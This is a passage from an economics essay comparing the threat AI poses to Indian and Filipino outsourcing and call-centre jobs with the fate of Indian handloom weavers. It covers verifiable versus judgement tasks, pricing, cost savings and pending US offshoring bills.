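Handloom weavers kept making patterned cloth because it was expensive to make on a power loom. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be work whose quality is hard to check. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible.

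METR also tested work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score work too. People's advantage on these tasks supports the comparison with patterned cloth for now, but the tests don't show how long it will last.

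This evidence also doesn't show that customers would pay more for human work if AI did it equally well. The Madras researchers found some employers going back to people after automation had lowered the quality of a service, but avoiding poor work isn't the same as preferring people. Nirmit Biswas, an analyst at Market Research Future, told Rest of World that large companies hire Indian IT firms partly to have someone responsible when a system fails. A supplier could keep its contract for that reason without keeping many workers, since it can take responsibility for work that AI mostly does. As with the earlier evidence from shops and art, it remains unclear whether buyers of office work value human involvement for its own sake.

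### Who keeps the savings

On 4 February 2026 India's main index of IT shares fell by nearly 6 per cent after Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. Investors feared that clients would use it for contract reviews, compliance and sales forecasts instead of paying Indian firms. The fall shows how seriously investors took the threat, but it is not evidence that clients had left.

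Many of these firms charge by the working day, so they lose revenue when AI shortens a project. A firm that charged a fixed price would keep the saving until a competitor offered a lower price.

Estimates of the work at risk vary widely. Ishan Talathi, co-founder of an Indian cloud company, told Rest of World that up to half of traditional outsourcing was exposed to AI. Biswas thought AI would affect roughly a fifth of the effort and a smaller share of revenue. Both estimates are opinions, and neither shows how many people the firms will need.

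Cheap labour also saves clients less as AI reduces the labour in each task. Rest of World says Indian labour can be 60 to 80 per cent cheaper than Western labour. Work that costs $100 in the United States would cost $20 to $40 in India, saving the client $60 to $80. If AI removes four-fifths of the labour in both countries, the same work costs $20 in the United States and $4 to $8 in India. The percentage saving is unchanged, but the client now saves only $12 to $16, which may not be worth the trouble of managing a supplier abroad.

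Low wages give Indian employers less reason to automate work for domestic customers, just as they once gave Indian cloth producers less reason to mechanise. The Madras researchers also stress the cost of access, and want investment to make the most capable AI affordable in India. These barriers to automation offer exporters little protection, because a bank in New York compares the price of AI with what it pays its own staff or its Indian supplier.

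Indian IT firms are trying to earn money from AI themselves. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, reported AI services revenue of $1.8 billion a year, around 5 per cent of its total. No other Indian IT firm had disclosed its AI revenue, according to Rest of World. The figure shows that an Indian company can sell AI work, but not how much profit remained after paying for the technology, or whether the work was new business or replaced older contracts.

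Call-centre companies expect savings too. Revelio reports that TP, a global operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Shareholders might keep those savings, or competition might pass them to clients and eventually to callers. The companies' targets don't show who will benefit, so the division of gains is much less clear for AI than for cotton, where buyers got cheaper cloth.

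Control over trade matches the weavers' experience more closely. Indian and Filipino workers have no vote on US rules about moving call-centre work, much as Indian weavers had none on Britain's cotton laws. Two bills in the US Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act and the HIRE Act, would make companies report plans to move such work abroad. The government would list those companies publicly and deny them federal grants and contracts. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026, according to HCAMag. The US Federal Communications Commission has also proposed measures to bring call-centre work back to the US.

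Even bills that never pass could affect employment. Punongbayan thinks clients might delay expanding in the Philippines because they fear new rules, and argues that researchers should study this effect separately from automation. If clients delay hiring in Manila or Bangalore while AI is also improving, headcounts will fall as they would if AI were replacing workers, even if American politics caused much of the decline.
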